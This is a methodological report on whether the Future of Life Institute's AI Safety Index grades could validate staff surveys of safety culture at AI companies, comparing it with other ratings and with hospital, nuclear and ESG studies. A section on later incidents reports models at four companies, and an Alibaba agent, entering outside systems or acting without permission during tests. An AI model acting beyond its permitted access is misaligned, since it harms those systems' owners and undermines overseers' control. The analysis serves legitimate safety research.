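Anthropic's grade went up even though the company withdrew its promise to stop work whatever competitors did, which makes the Index awkward for a survey designer to use as a criterion. Such a promise is hard to keep, so it is better evidence of a company's priorities than a detailed list of risk categories. Engineers who joined Anthropic partly because of the promise might well answer a survey question about management's commitment less favourably after its withdrawal.

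In the companies' defense, leaders who no longer believe they could keep a promise may be acting more honestly by withdrawing it, and their engineers may keep testing models as carefully as before. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that these offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop simultaneously on terms everyone can verify. None of the proposals specifies what would trigger a pause or end it.

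### Anthropic's governance grade

Anthropic's score for Governance & Accountability, the domain closest to safety culture, fell sharply from 3.7 (A-) in Summer 2025 to 2.82 (B-) in Winter 2025. It fell while the institute was praising Anthropic for improving its governance by sharing more about its whistleblowing policy.

The most likely explanation is that the Future of Life Institute moved lobbying on AI safety laws from this domain to Information Sharing between the Summer and Winter 2025 editions. The institute reported that the panel had treated lobbying as a significant factor in the domain's Summer grades. If the move affected the scores, companies whose political positions had helped them should have lost points, and companies whose positions had hurt them should have gained points. The table compares the scores with the panel's comments on lobbying.

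| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Change | Panel's view of its lobbying, Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.70 | 2.54 | +0.84 | Marked down |
| Google DeepMind | 1.00 | 1.80 | +0.80 | Marked down |
| Meta | 0.85 | 1.28 | +0.43 | Marked down |
| DeepSeek | 1.35 | 1.14 | −0.21 | No comment |
| Z.ai | 1.35 | 1.08 | −0.27 | No comment |
| xAI | 1.85 | 1.20 | −0.65 | Credited |
| Anthropic | 3.70 | 2.82 | −0.88 | Credited |

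Grades rose for all three companies that the panel had marked down, and fell the most for the two it had credited, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic had partly endorsed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, and opposed a federal override of state AI laws. xAI's chief executive had publicly supported SB 1047.

Other developments may have contributed to the two biggest gains. OpenAI's restructuring left its nonprofit with more control than one reviewer had expected, and Google DeepMind gave the institute details of its whistleblowing policy. But these don't explain why Anthropic's grade fell after it disclosed more about its own whistleblowing policy. Some panellists may also have kept counting lobbying under governance, because the institute's description of the domain still mentioned companies' messages about legislation.

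Lobbying positions come from a company's leaders and policy staff, so removing them probably made the governance grade a better match for a safety culture survey. But the change means researchers shouldn't combine the Summer 2025 governance grades with later ones as if they measured the same thing. Anthropic's grade went up again, to a B, in Summer 2026. By then the company had published its whistleblowing policy.

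### Separating the causes

A change in a company's conduct is easiest to recognise when it has a date and clearly belongs to one domain. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic began training its models on customers' conversations by default. The panel had previously praised it for being the only company that did not. Its Current Harms score then fell from 2.80 to 2.43, and the institute named the new policy as one of the reasons.

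The indicators also changed in the Winter 2025 edition. The institute removed two tests of how well models resist attacks, because it couldn't repeat them on newer models, and added benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. OpenAI's Current Harms score fell from 3.00 to 1.77, the largest drop of any domain score in that edition. The new benchmarks may explain part of the drop, but the panel was also assessing a newer model, GPT-5 instead of o3, and the institute was urging OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among users.

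The two newest indicators, on safety incidents and military use, are also in Current Harms. Although they mostly record bad news, the grades of Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rose in that domain, and only those of Meta and DeepSeek fell. The new indicators also can't explain the points that xAI and DeepSeek lost in other domains.

When most companies' grades fall together, the panel is more likely to have become stricter. In Summer 2026, Risk Assessment grades fell for six of the eight companies graded in both editions. Google DeepMind kept its C+, and only Meta improved. All six may have become less careful within seven months, but the panellists may also have raised their expectations as models became more dangerous, or the two who left may have been more generous than the one who joined.

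Six people sat on both the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 panels. The institute could publish their average grades for both editions without naming anyone, so readers could see how much of each grade change remained when the graders were the same.

Finally, the changes in score could be due to chance. The earlier illustration, which assumed how much panellists disagree, gave an overall score a typical error of 0.14 to 0.35 points, so a change between two scores would have a typical error of 0.20 to 0.49 points. If the error is 0.20, DeepSeek's loss of 0.55 points and xAI's loss of 0.52 are too large to be chance, but if it is 0.49, they could easily be.

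The higher figure seems too pessimistic, at least for the leaders. From Winter 2025 to Summer 2026, the scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved by only 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07 points, while those of the other five companies moved by 0.33 points on average. Panellists have far more to read about the leaders, so they probably disagree less about them. But steady scores can still be wrong, because a returning panellist who overrates a company will probably overrate it again.

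### If culture changes slowly

If safety culture takes years to change, the large swings lower in the table must mostly reflect something else. A survey at DeepSeek might have given nearly the same result in June 2025, November 2025 and June 2026, while the company's index scores were 0.37, 1.02 and 0.47. Whether the survey agreed with the index would then have depended on when researchers compared them.

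Defenders of the index can reply that it is meant to record what companies do, which can change quickly, so a score that never changed would be a worse measure of safety practice. A company can withdraw a promise in an afternoon, and one badly designed image tool can cause a scandal within days. The institute has also kept its indicators largely stable, partly so that readers can follow each company over time.

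Culture may also change faster at AI companies than at a nuclear plant, because they hire quickly and can lose whole teams. In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute said OpenAI fell from a D- to an F in Existential Safety because of its "deteriorating safety culture". One reviewer wrote that the company had lost most of its safety researchers. The panel also pointed to broken commitments on Superalignment, OpenAI's project on controlling AI systems smarter than people.

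But OpenAI was back up to a D by Winter 2025 and reached a D+ in Summer 2026. The institute attributed the better grades of OpenAI and the other two leaders mainly to their published research and their plans for managing risk, and did not report that OpenAI's culture had recovered. The F, which accompanied the panel's harshest comment on a company's culture, was only 0.03 points short of a D-.

The defenders' reply is good for readers who want to know what companies are doing now. It is less helpful to survey designers, because a grade can accurately record a new policy or a scandal while the staff's habits stay the same. Survey designers could reduce this problem by averaging a company's scores over several editions. Across Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, xAI's average is 0.91 and DeepSeek's is about 0.75. But an average would also hide a real change in culture, such as the one that may be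 under way at Meta.

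## Agreement with other ratings and with later incidents

Averaging makes the scores steadier but doesn't show whether they are right. To test that, researchers can compare the index with other ratings of the same companies, or check whether companies with better grades later have fewer accidents.

### Two other ratings

SaferAI, the nonprofit whose indicators the institute uses for the Safety Frameworks domain, also publishes its own ratings. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the topic and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Overall scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. The researchers ignored model cards and research papers, partly because large companies publish more of them.

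The other rating, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), measures openness. It scored thirteen developers on 100 indicators, with a point for each item that a company discloses in enough detail. Some items concern safety, such as whether the company tests a model's risks before release. Many others concern commercial secrets, such as where the company got its training data and how much computing power it used.

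Both ratings date from December 2025, when the Winter 2025 edition came out. The table shows how the eight companies that the institute also grades rank against one another in the transparency index. It includes their points where the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives them.

| Company | SaferAI score | Place in the transparency index | Place in the AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | Place in the AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 |
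|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 21% | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| xAI | 16% | 8 (14 points) | 4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | no framework | 4 (32 points) | 7 | 8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | no framework | 6 (26 points) | 8 | 6 |
| Mistral | no framework | 7 | not graded | 9 |
| Z.ai | no framework | not scored | 5 | 5 |

Meta and DeepSeek are within a point of each other in the transparency index, so their order could be reversed. The index also covers Google and Alibaba as whole companies rather than just their AI divisions.

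### How well the orders match

The next table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the index and each of the other ratings, using only the companies they share.

| Comparison | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's overall score and the overall grade (5 companies) | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| SaferAI's risk governance score and the Governance & Accountability grade (5 companies) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
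| Transparency index and the overall grade (7 companies, then 8) | 0.71 | 0.79 |

These correlations are fairly high, but with only five companies they could arise by chance. A random order would produce a correlation of at least 0.70 about 12% of the time, and at least 0.90 about 4% of the time. The correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.90 only because Meta overtook xAI. SaferAI's scores are also older than the Summer 2026 grades. They predate the new framework that Anthropic published in February 2026, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July.

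The agreement with the transparency index depends heavily on the three leaders. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the correlation is −0.40 for the remaining four companies in Winter 2025 and 0.20 for the remaining five in Summer 2026. Swapping the ranks of Meta and DeepSeek would raise both figures, but four or five companies are too few to show whether the ratings agree. The other ratings therefore mostly confirm that the leaders are ahead, which was already the most stable result in the grades.

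The governance comparison matters most for safety culture. SaferAI's risk governance score covers decision-making, internal challenge, audits, board oversight, risk culture and transparency, as described in each company's framework. Anthropic (49%) and OpenAI (35%) lead here too, but Google DeepMind comes last of the five with 11%, behind xAI (16%) and Meta (15%). The panel put Google DeepMind third in Governance & Accountability in both editions. Both results can be right, because the panel also considers whistleblowing and legal structure. But a survey designer comparing safety culture at Google DeepMind and xAI would reach opposite conclusions depending on which rating they used.

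The ratings of Google DeepMind's and Meta's safety frameworks also show how much these assessments depend on judgement. SaferAI rates Meta's framework one percentage point higher, while the panel in Winter 2025 rated Google DeepMind's 0.83 grade points higher in Safety Frameworks. Stelling and colleagues preferred Meta's more explicit account of how a catastrophe might happen and its firmer promises to monitor models after release. They marked Google DeepMind down for discretionary wording, such as measures that "may be updated if deemed necessary".

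The panel may have had good reasons to disagree, because a framework can state a weak promise clearly. SaferAI scores whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. But the panellists may also have shown a halo effect, letting Google DeepMind's strong research record influence their view of its framework.

### Shared evidence

SaferAI supplies some of the evidence used by the institute's panel, so agreement between their ratings is less convincing than agreement between raters who work separately. The overlap may have been greater a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), one of the Summer 2025 evidence sheets, contains percentage scores for five companies on criteria that match SaferAI's. Meta has 33%, Anthropic 28%, OpenAI 27%, Google DeepMind 17% and xAI 5%. A panellist who read that sheet saw another rater's scores, or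 something very like them, before choosing a grade.

SaferAI released a round of ratings on 17 July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The Summer 2025 edition of the Index came out the same day. The Future of Life Institute told its newsletter readers that SaferAI's results were similar to its own, with Anthropic first and OpenAI second. The comparison was accurate, but the agreement was weaker confirmation of the Index than readers may have assumed.

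AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, which fits the panel's order better than SaferAI's ratings do. But the panel's evidence includes AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, so a company with a long list will tend to do well in both ratings.

The transparency index is more independent because its researchers chose their own indicators and collected their own evidence. They still relied on company websites, model cards, research papers, reports to regulators and what the companies told them. A company that publishes little therefore tends to score badly in all of these ratings.

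An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20% of the variation in each of two ratings comes from safety culture, 50% from how much the companies disclose, and 30% from errors that the two ratings don't share. If culture and disclosure are unrelated, the correlation between the ratings is

0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70

Each rating's correlation with safety culture is only √0.20, or about 0.45. If culture instead accounted for 50% and disclosure for 20%, the ratings would still correlate at 0.70, but each would correlate with culture at √0.50, or about 0.71. Comparing the ratings with each other therefore can't show which case is true.

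### Agreement with a measure of openness

A high correlation with the transparency index counts partly against the AI Safety Index as a measure of safety culture, because the two would also correlate highly if the Safety Index measured only how much companies disclose. A criterion for safety culture should agree more closely with other evidence about culture than with measures of something else.

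Some of the hundred items in the transparency index relate to how a company treats safety. A company gets one point for disclosing a whistleblower protection policy and another if an internal or external body reviews its models before release. But these are only two items, and disclosing a policy is weak evidence that the policy is good.

Companies can also raise their transparency scores with effort. After Wan and colleagues sent out the first scores, companies clarified or updated an average of about 19 items each, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all finished in the middle of the table. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little benefit in a very good one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that scores depend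 mainly on how much each company prioritizes transparency.

A company's willingness to cooperate can also vary between ratings. Z.ai has always answered the institute's questionnaire but didn't respond to the transparency researchers, so it has no transparency score. Anthropic let those researchers compile its report and still scored higher than the other seven companies in the table.

The transparency index improves on the AI Safety Index by showing how often its scorers agreed. Two people separately scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and the researchers report that the two scores matched for 89.4% of them. SaferAI publishes no such figure, but it publishes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 of its scores. The institute gives no figure for its panel either, but agreement there is probably lower, because letter grades for a whole domain are harder to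 agree on than yes-or-no items.

### Incidents after the grades

Later incidents could be a better test of the index than other ratings, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of a policy. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the Summer 2026 edition on 3 June. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered outside systems without permission during tests.

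These are the four highest-graded companies, so on a naive count, good grades would predict more incidents. Suppose a thorough search found nothing comparable at the other five. There are 126 ways to pick four companies out of nine, so the chance of picking exactly the top four at random would be less than 1%. Taken at face value, this would be statistically significant evidence that the index ranks companies in reverse order.

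A company that hasn't announced an incident may still have had one. A fair search would have to cover Chinese and French sources as carefully as English ones. The result would also depend on which incidents count as comparable. Alibaba Cloud, which received a D-, had an incident before June in which an AI agent acted without permission. A broader definition or an earlier starting date might include it.

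Even a complete list of announced incidents would be hard to interpret. The number that a company reports depends on four things:

reports = test runs × chance of an incident per run × share noticed × share disclosed

The table applies this formula to two hypothetical developers, Cedar and Elm.

| | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of an incident per run | 0.1% | 0.5% |
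| Expected incidents | 10 | 5 |
| Share the company notices | 80% | 20% |
| Share of those it discloses | 75% | 50% |
| Expected reports | 6 | 0.5 |

Each of Elm's test runs is five times as likely to go wrong as one of Cedar's, yet Cedar would report twelve times as many incidents. Elm would report none about 60% of the time. A panel that gave Cedar the better grade would be right about which company runs its tests more safely, but would look wrong if judged by incident counts.

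### Five explanations

The incidents at the top four companies have at least five possible explanations, and more than one may be true. The table lists evidence that would support each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| More capable models | The same company's weaker models stay within bounds in the same tests |
| More testing | The difference between companies shrinks when researchers divide incidents by test runs |
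| Better detection | Outsiders who search every company's logs with the same tools find similar rates everywhere |
| Readier disclosure | Victims or regulators know of incidents that other companies never announced |
| Weak safety practice | Staff skipped their own precautions, managers ignored warnings, or the same mistake happened twice |

Capability almost certainly plays some part, since a model can't get into an outside system without the skill to do so. The Future of Life Institute opens its Summer 2026 report with Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies in April. A less capable model might stay out of outside systems even if its testers are careless.

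The amount of testing a company does is a particular problem for this use of the index because it affects both grades and incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for Risk Assessment, Meta got a D+, and the other five got a D- or an F. Reviewers thought most of those five offered little or nothing to assess. A company that hardly tests its models for dangerous abilities gets a bad grade and has few chances of an accident during a test. Good grades would therefore be somewhat linked to such accidents even if every company were equally careful.

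Companies that monitor their models closely and report serious incidents should get better grades, but they should also have more incidents on the public record. Incident counts would be easier to interpret if they showed who found each incident first. An incident that a company noticed itself and announced within days is evidence that its monitoring and openness worked, while one that it confirmed only after the victim or a journalist had found out is not.

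Weak safety practice is the explanation that would count against the companies, and the raters had given some warning of it. Stelling and colleagues had found that measures against loss of control were underdeveloped throughout the industry, and that companies mostly described research they hoped to do. In the Summer 2026 edition of the Index, reviewers complained that companies paid too little attention to the risks of using models internally before release.

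The incidents are also consistent with the absolute level of the grades. No company got more than a C+ for Risk Assessment or a D+ for Existential Safety, and a company with those grades could be expected to have accidents. The incidents might be evidence against the order of the companies, but researchers would need comparable information about all nine to judge that.

### Making incidents a fairer test

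Researchers would first have to date each incident by when it happened. If a model entered an outside system in May and the company announced it in August, the incident came before the close of evidence, and the Summer 2026 grades can't have predicted it. The incident might still show that the panel lacked an important fact when it assigned the grades.

A test of the grades against an incident must also use only grades given before that incident. Major safety incidents are now one of the index's indicators, so the panel may well consider this summer's incidents in the next edition. If it lowers a company's grade because of one, that grade will agree with the incident record by construction.

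A count also gives the same weight to a harmless error stopped within minutes and a break-in that went unnoticed for weeks. Researchers could instead compare how long each company took to notice, whether its own staff raised the alarm, whether they had the authority to stop the test, and whether the company fixed the cause. These details are closer to safety culture than the number of incidents is, and researchers could ask staff about them directly in a survey. They could also use these details to compare the four companies with known incidents, which all look the same in a count of affected companies.

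## Studies comparing staff surveys with outside ratings in other industries

Hospitals and nuclear power plants have to report many of their failures, so researchers can compare staff surveys there with records that the staff didn't write. The results roughly indicate how much agreement a survey designer could hope for at AI companies. Other studies examine ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. These studies didn't use staff surveys, but the raters work much as the institute does, by piecing together what companies disclose.

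### Hospital scores

In *Exploring relationships between hospital patient safety culture and Consumer Reports safety scores*, Smith, Yount and Sorra (2017) compared hospitals' safety scores from Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, with answers to the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture from 140,316 staff at 164 hospitals. This is the study most similar to a comparison of the index with a staff survey. The Consumer Reports score runs from 0 to 100. Like the index, the score averages several equally weighted parts, but its five parts all come from federal data on infections, deaths and other results of care.

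Hospitals with better survey results tended to have better safety scores, but the link was weak. After the researchers allowed for size, ownership and teaching status, the standardised regression coefficient was 0.24, which can be read roughly like a correlation, where 0 means no link. A hospital whose share of favourable answers was 5 percentage points higher than another's would score about 2 points higher on the 100-point scale.

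The table shows how the average survey result related to each part of the score. Positive numbers mean that a better culture went with better results.

| Part of the Consumer Reports score | Coefficient | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Communication about medicines and discharge | 0.30 | Yes |
| Infections caught in hospital | 0.14 | No |
| Appropriate use of scans | 0.09 | No |
| Readmissions | 0.04 | No |
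| Deaths | 0.04 | No |

The only clear link is between the staff survey and Consumer Reports' communication rating, which comes from a survey of patients. Staff opinions therefore agreed best with patients' opinions, and hardly at all with deaths. Hospitals where colleagues get on well may simply have cheerful staff who also explain things patiently. Teamwork within units was the staff survey topic with the strongest link, which fits that explanation.

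Some survey topics were more strongly related to outcomes than the average. Hospitals had fewer infections where staff heard about errors and what managers had changed because of them (0.24), and where managers seemed to support patient safety (0.19). But the researchers tested sixty combinations of a survey topic and a part of the score, so about three would look significant by chance. One significant result also went the wrong way, since hospitals where staff reported mistakes more often had more readmissions.

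Smith and colleagues conclude that the survey and the score are, for the most part, valid measures that complement each other. That seems generous for a coefficient of 0.24, most of which comes from one of five parts. They do caution that only 164 of the 419 hospitals they asked for permission agreed, and that they couldn't tell whether the staff who answered were typical of their hospitals or whether culture had caused the better results. Some of the figures on deaths were up to four years older than the survey, which may be why they found no link between deaths and the survey results.

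An earlier study, *Exploring relationships between hospital patient safety culture and adverse events* (Mardon, Khanna and Sorra, 2010), used complications during the hospital stay instead of a published score. It compared 15 measures of culture with a combined rate of eight kinds of complication at 179 hospitals, adjusted for differences between patients. Nearly all the relationships were in the expected direction, which is negative because better culture should mean fewer complications. Seven of the 15 were significant, with coefficients from −0.15 to −0.41.

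A link with complications is better evidence than a link with patients' opinions. But the complications all occurred in 2005, and the researchers collected the survey answers in 2005 and 2006. Complications could therefore have led staff to rate safety lower, rather than a poor safety culture leading to complications. Mardon and colleagues also left open whether improving a hospital's culture would reduce harm.

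The Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grade would be a closer parallel to the index because it uses letter grades. *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality* compared these grades with patient surveys across the United States and found that hospitals with higher grades generally had more satisfied patients. Nurse communication was among the topics most clearly linked to an A. Patients can tell whether a nurse explained something, but not whether she would dare to contradict a surgeon. In 2017, Smith and colleagues had called for the Leapfrog ratings to be compared with staff surveys.

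Researchers can also compare units within organisations. Lawton, O'Hara and colleagues (2015), in *Can staff and patient perspectives on hospital safety predict harm-free care?*, surveyed staff and patients on 33 wards run by only three British hospital trusts. A survey at three AI companies could produce results for dozens of teams. But the index grades only whole companies, so researchers couldn't use it to check the results for individual teams.

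### Nuclear plants and their inspectors

Nuclear power gives a stronger test because government inspectors go into the plants. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a 2010 survey of staff at 63 American sites, 97% of those operating. One of the three researchers worked for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that owned the survey data, and the other two worked for the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

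The survey organisers invited about 100 people from each plant, chosen at random from a list of its personnel. They received 2,876 usable responses, an average of 46 per plant. The researchers compared each plant's average score with eleven measures of performance, first for 2010 and then for 2011. The table shows the correlations for eight of them. A high value is bad on every measure, so a useful survey should produce negative correlations.

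| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety concerns that personnel took to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that inspectors linked to wider weaknesses | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Level of oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Harmful events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
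| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Accidents that injured workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Six of the eleven correlations were significant in 2010 and seven in 2011. If the survey scores had been unrelated to the measures, about one of the 22 correlations would have been significant by chance. Morrow and colleagues write that the correlations tended to be stronger in the same year than in the next. For the overall survey score, however, the averages across all eleven measures are almost equal, at −0.26 and −0.27, which suggests that a survey might warn of later problems.

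However, a plant with problems in 2010 probably still had some of them in 2011. The researchers didn't adjust for earlier performance, so staff may have been describing problems that everyone already knew about. Staff answered the survey between June and August 2010, when about half of that year's shutdowns and inspections may already have happened. The researchers warn that a single survey can't establish cause and effect, and that they don't know whether the results apply to other industries.

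The inspectors are the closest equivalent to the index's panel because they also have to make judgments. When they find a fault, such as a worker doing maintenance without an approved work order, they can record it as a sign of a broader weakness in how the plant controls its work. But inspectors can observe the work itself, while panellists grading an AI company have to rely mostly on published documents.

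The concerns that staff took to the regulator are especially relevant to the index's whistleblowing indicators. The regulator received an average of six such reports per site in 2010, but 66 about one site. Plants had fewer reports in the following year if staff were more willing to raise concerns internally (−0.38) and if they saw their colleagues as more questioning (−0.48). This is probably because people who trust their managers to fix a problem have less need to go to the regulator.

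The same reasoning could apply to AI companies, but the panel has only a few publicised cases, many of them unrelated to AI safety. A regulator with a permanent reporting channel for every company could compare the number of reports across companies, though a low number would still be ambiguous.

Worker injuries, the measure people most often associate with safety, did not correlate significantly with the overall survey score in either year. A plant may have few falls and cuts but run its reactor carelessly. Similarly, in the Current Harms domain, a company's record on chatbot lawsuits may reveal little about how its researchers test for dangerous capabilities.

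Morrow and colleagues also found that answers to questions about staff's own duty were unrelated to most of the performance measures. Staff agreed almost unanimously with these statements, such as that it was their responsibility to raise concerns, and the average score was 6.54 out of 7. Questions about managers and colleagues worked better. An AI survey would probably have the same problem, because few engineers would say that safety isn't their responsibility.

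### How strong a link to expect

The correlations in nuclear power are close to those in other industries. Morrow and colleagues cite three reviews of earlier research in which the average correlations between safety culture and accidents or injuries ranged from −0.22 to −0.39. The correlations with employees' own reports of how safely they behaved were much stronger, from 0.43 to 0.61. Because that difference probably arises in part from the same people answering both sets of questions, a cautious designer would put more trust in the correlations with accidents and injuries.

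A correlation of 0.3 between a staff survey and the index's grades would be ordinary, even if both measures were reasonably good. A correlation of 0.8 would be far above any in these studies, and researchers should then ask whether companies' reputations had influenced both the staff and the panel.

One good reason to expect a stronger link among AI companies is that their safety cultures may vary more than those of American nuclear plants, which share a regulator, a technology and an industry body. The index covers both companies with elaborate safety departments and companies that publish almost nothing. If their cultures differ as much as their grades do, even a rough survey might put them in roughly the right order. The figures from hospitals and power plants are therefore a guide to what is normal, but those for AI companies could be higher.

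They also come from studies of dozens or hundreds of organisations. Morrow and colleagues describe an earlier study of 13 offshore oil and gas installations, in which staff surveys correlated with accidents in the expected direction, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. The index covers even fewer companies.

### Ratings that depend on disclosure

Investors use ESG ratings to judge companies' environmental, social and governance records. Like the institute, the raters combine many indicators and depend heavily on what companies choose to report. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading ESG raters on the same 924 companies.

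The correlations between pairs of ESG raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, while credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. One reason for the difference is that credit raters all estimate the same thing, the chance that a company will fail to repay its debts. ESG raters, like the index's panellists, first have to decide what good conduct means.

The average correlation between raters was 0.53 for environmental ratings, 0.42 for social ones and 0.30 for governance. Governance here mostly means boards, audits and executives' pay, so it overlaps only partly with the institute's Governance & Accountability domain, but the low correlation is still a reason to be cautious about relying on that domain. The raters often disagreed even about simple facts. Their scores for whether the same person is both chairperson and chief executive, which anyone can look up, correlated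 at only 0.59.

Berg and colleagues attributed the disagreement to three sources. The table shows each source's share and an example of how it might arise among raters of AI companies.

| Source of disagreement | Share | Possible example for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the same topic differently | 56% | One rater judges whistleblowing by the written policy, another by known cases of retaliation |
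| Covering different topics | 38% | One rater includes lobbying and another leaves it out |
| Giving topics different weights | 6% | One rater counts legal structure twice as heavily as another does |

Weights explain only a small share of the disagreement between ESG ratings, which is mildly reassuring because each of the institute's panellists chooses their own. The panellists also share a list of indicators, which removes most of the disagreement about topics. How they interpret the evidence probably matters more. But ESG ratings combine dozens of topics, so changing one weight has little effect, whereas it has more effect in a domain with only four indicators.

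Berg and colleagues also found that raters who scored a company highly on one topic tended to score it highly on the others. This halo effect explained 15% of the variation in topic scores, after the researchers allowed for the company and the topic. The index could have the same problem because some panellists grade several domains. The institute could check for this by having different people grade each domain and seeing whether the grades became less alike.

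Raters agreed less on narrow topics than on broad ones. Their scores for water and energy correlated at 0.36 and 0.38 on average, compared with 0.53 for the environment as a whole, probably because some errors cancel out when raters combine topics. A survey designer using the index therefore faces a trade-off, because the governance grade is closer to safety culture than the overall grade is but may contain more error.

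### Good policies and bad records

Agreement between raters would matter less if each rating predicted what companies did next. In *How well do social ratings actually measure corporate social responsibility?*, Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009) tested whether ratings from KLD, then the most widely used rater, did so. KLD listed a company's environmental "strengths" and "concerns" separately, so the researchers could compare each list with the company's pollution and violations of environmental rules.

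KLD's concerns summarised past performance fairly well, and companies with more concerns had slightly more pollution and violations in later years. The strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations. Chatterji and colleagues also found that KLD did not make the best use of public data, so a careful reader of government records might have done better than the rating.

Most of the index's indicators resemble KLD's strengths because they record whether a company has a safety framework, a whistleblowing policy or a programme of outside testing. Fewer record concerns, such as major safety incidents and known cases of retaliation. If the KLD result applied to AI companies, the concerns would be more informative than the strengths, and researchers might learn more by comparing a staff survey with documented failures than with the overall grade. They would still have to allow for the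 closer scrutiny that large companies get.

*Imitate or Differentiate?* compared several raters of social responsibility, with less encouraging results. The ratings correlated weakly with one another, and highly rated companies were as likely as poorly rated ones to be involved in later scandals. Scandals are a cruder measure than pollution records, since they depend partly on how closely a company is watched. Even so, the result doesn't support using such ratings as a proxy for how people behave inside a company.

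The index's grades may well be better than a typical ESG rating, because its panellists are specialists who study nine companies closely, whereas an ESG rater may cover thousands. The panellists can also notice when a company's conduct contradicts its policy, as they did with Meta. But the institute hasn't shown that earlier grades predict later conduct, and the ESG research gives little reason to assume that they do.

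### What AI companies lack

The table compares the conditions in the hospital and nuclear studies with those for the index.

| | Hospitals | Nuclear plants | Companies in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number compared | 164 and 179 | 63 | 9 |
| Who looks inside | Patients, who answer their own survey | Government inspectors | Nobody on the panel's behalf |
| Where the evidence comes from | Mostly federal data | The regulator and an industry body | Mostly the companies' own publications |
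| How researchers compare like with like | Adjustment for differences between patients | Shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation | No common unit |
| Measured outcomes | Infections, complications and deaths | Shutdowns, errors and lost production | Mainly in one domain of six |

A reactor that has two emergency shutdowns in a month of operation has a higher shutdown rate than one that has two in a full year, and the regulator adjusts its figures for how long each reactor ran. Nobody publishes a comparable rate for AI companies, such as safety incidents per thousand test runs.

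Governments could reduce some of these differences by giving inspectors access to AI companies and requiring the companies to report incidents in a standard form. The number of companies and the variety among them are harder to change. A nuclear plant in Ohio does much the same work as one in Texas, but Mistral and Google DeepMind differ in size, products and how they release models.

Morrow and colleagues showed that staff answers at nuclear power plants agree moderately with inspection findings and plant records. That supports using a staff survey at an AI company, provided the questions work there too. It is very little evidence about whether experts reading documents would agree with the same staff, so it can't be used to validate the index. The ESG studies are closer to the index in method, and their results are much less encouraging.

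Access to staff may be the hardest condition to reproduce. The nuclear survey missed only two sites, one because it was already taking part in another survey and the other because of an administrative mistake. In the hospital study, which depended on permission, more than half of the organisations did not take part. AI companies could also refuse, and those expecting a good result would probably be the most likely to agree.

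## What a comparison with a staff survey could show

As of late November 2026, nobody seems to have published a safety culture survey with separate results for each leading AI company, so anyone who wanted to compare staff answers with the index would have to collect the answers first.

### The nearest things to a staff survey

The closest existing survey is an anonymous one that AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, developed with Coventry University. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks about awareness of concerns, barriers to raising them, how they are evaluated, and the channels for reporting them. AIWI plans to publish a report but says it doesn't compare or rank companies, and respondents needn't name their employer. People are probably more honest as a result, because their answers can't affect how their company compares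 with others. However, the report may contain no company-level results to correlate with the Index's grades.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Their reasons included fear of being blacklisted in the industry (42%) and fear of losing equity (40%). These are the right topics for a safety culture survey. But the 82% is for AI workers in general, and the question combined safety concerns with concerns about capability and accuracy, so some people may have been thinking of an exaggerated sales claim.

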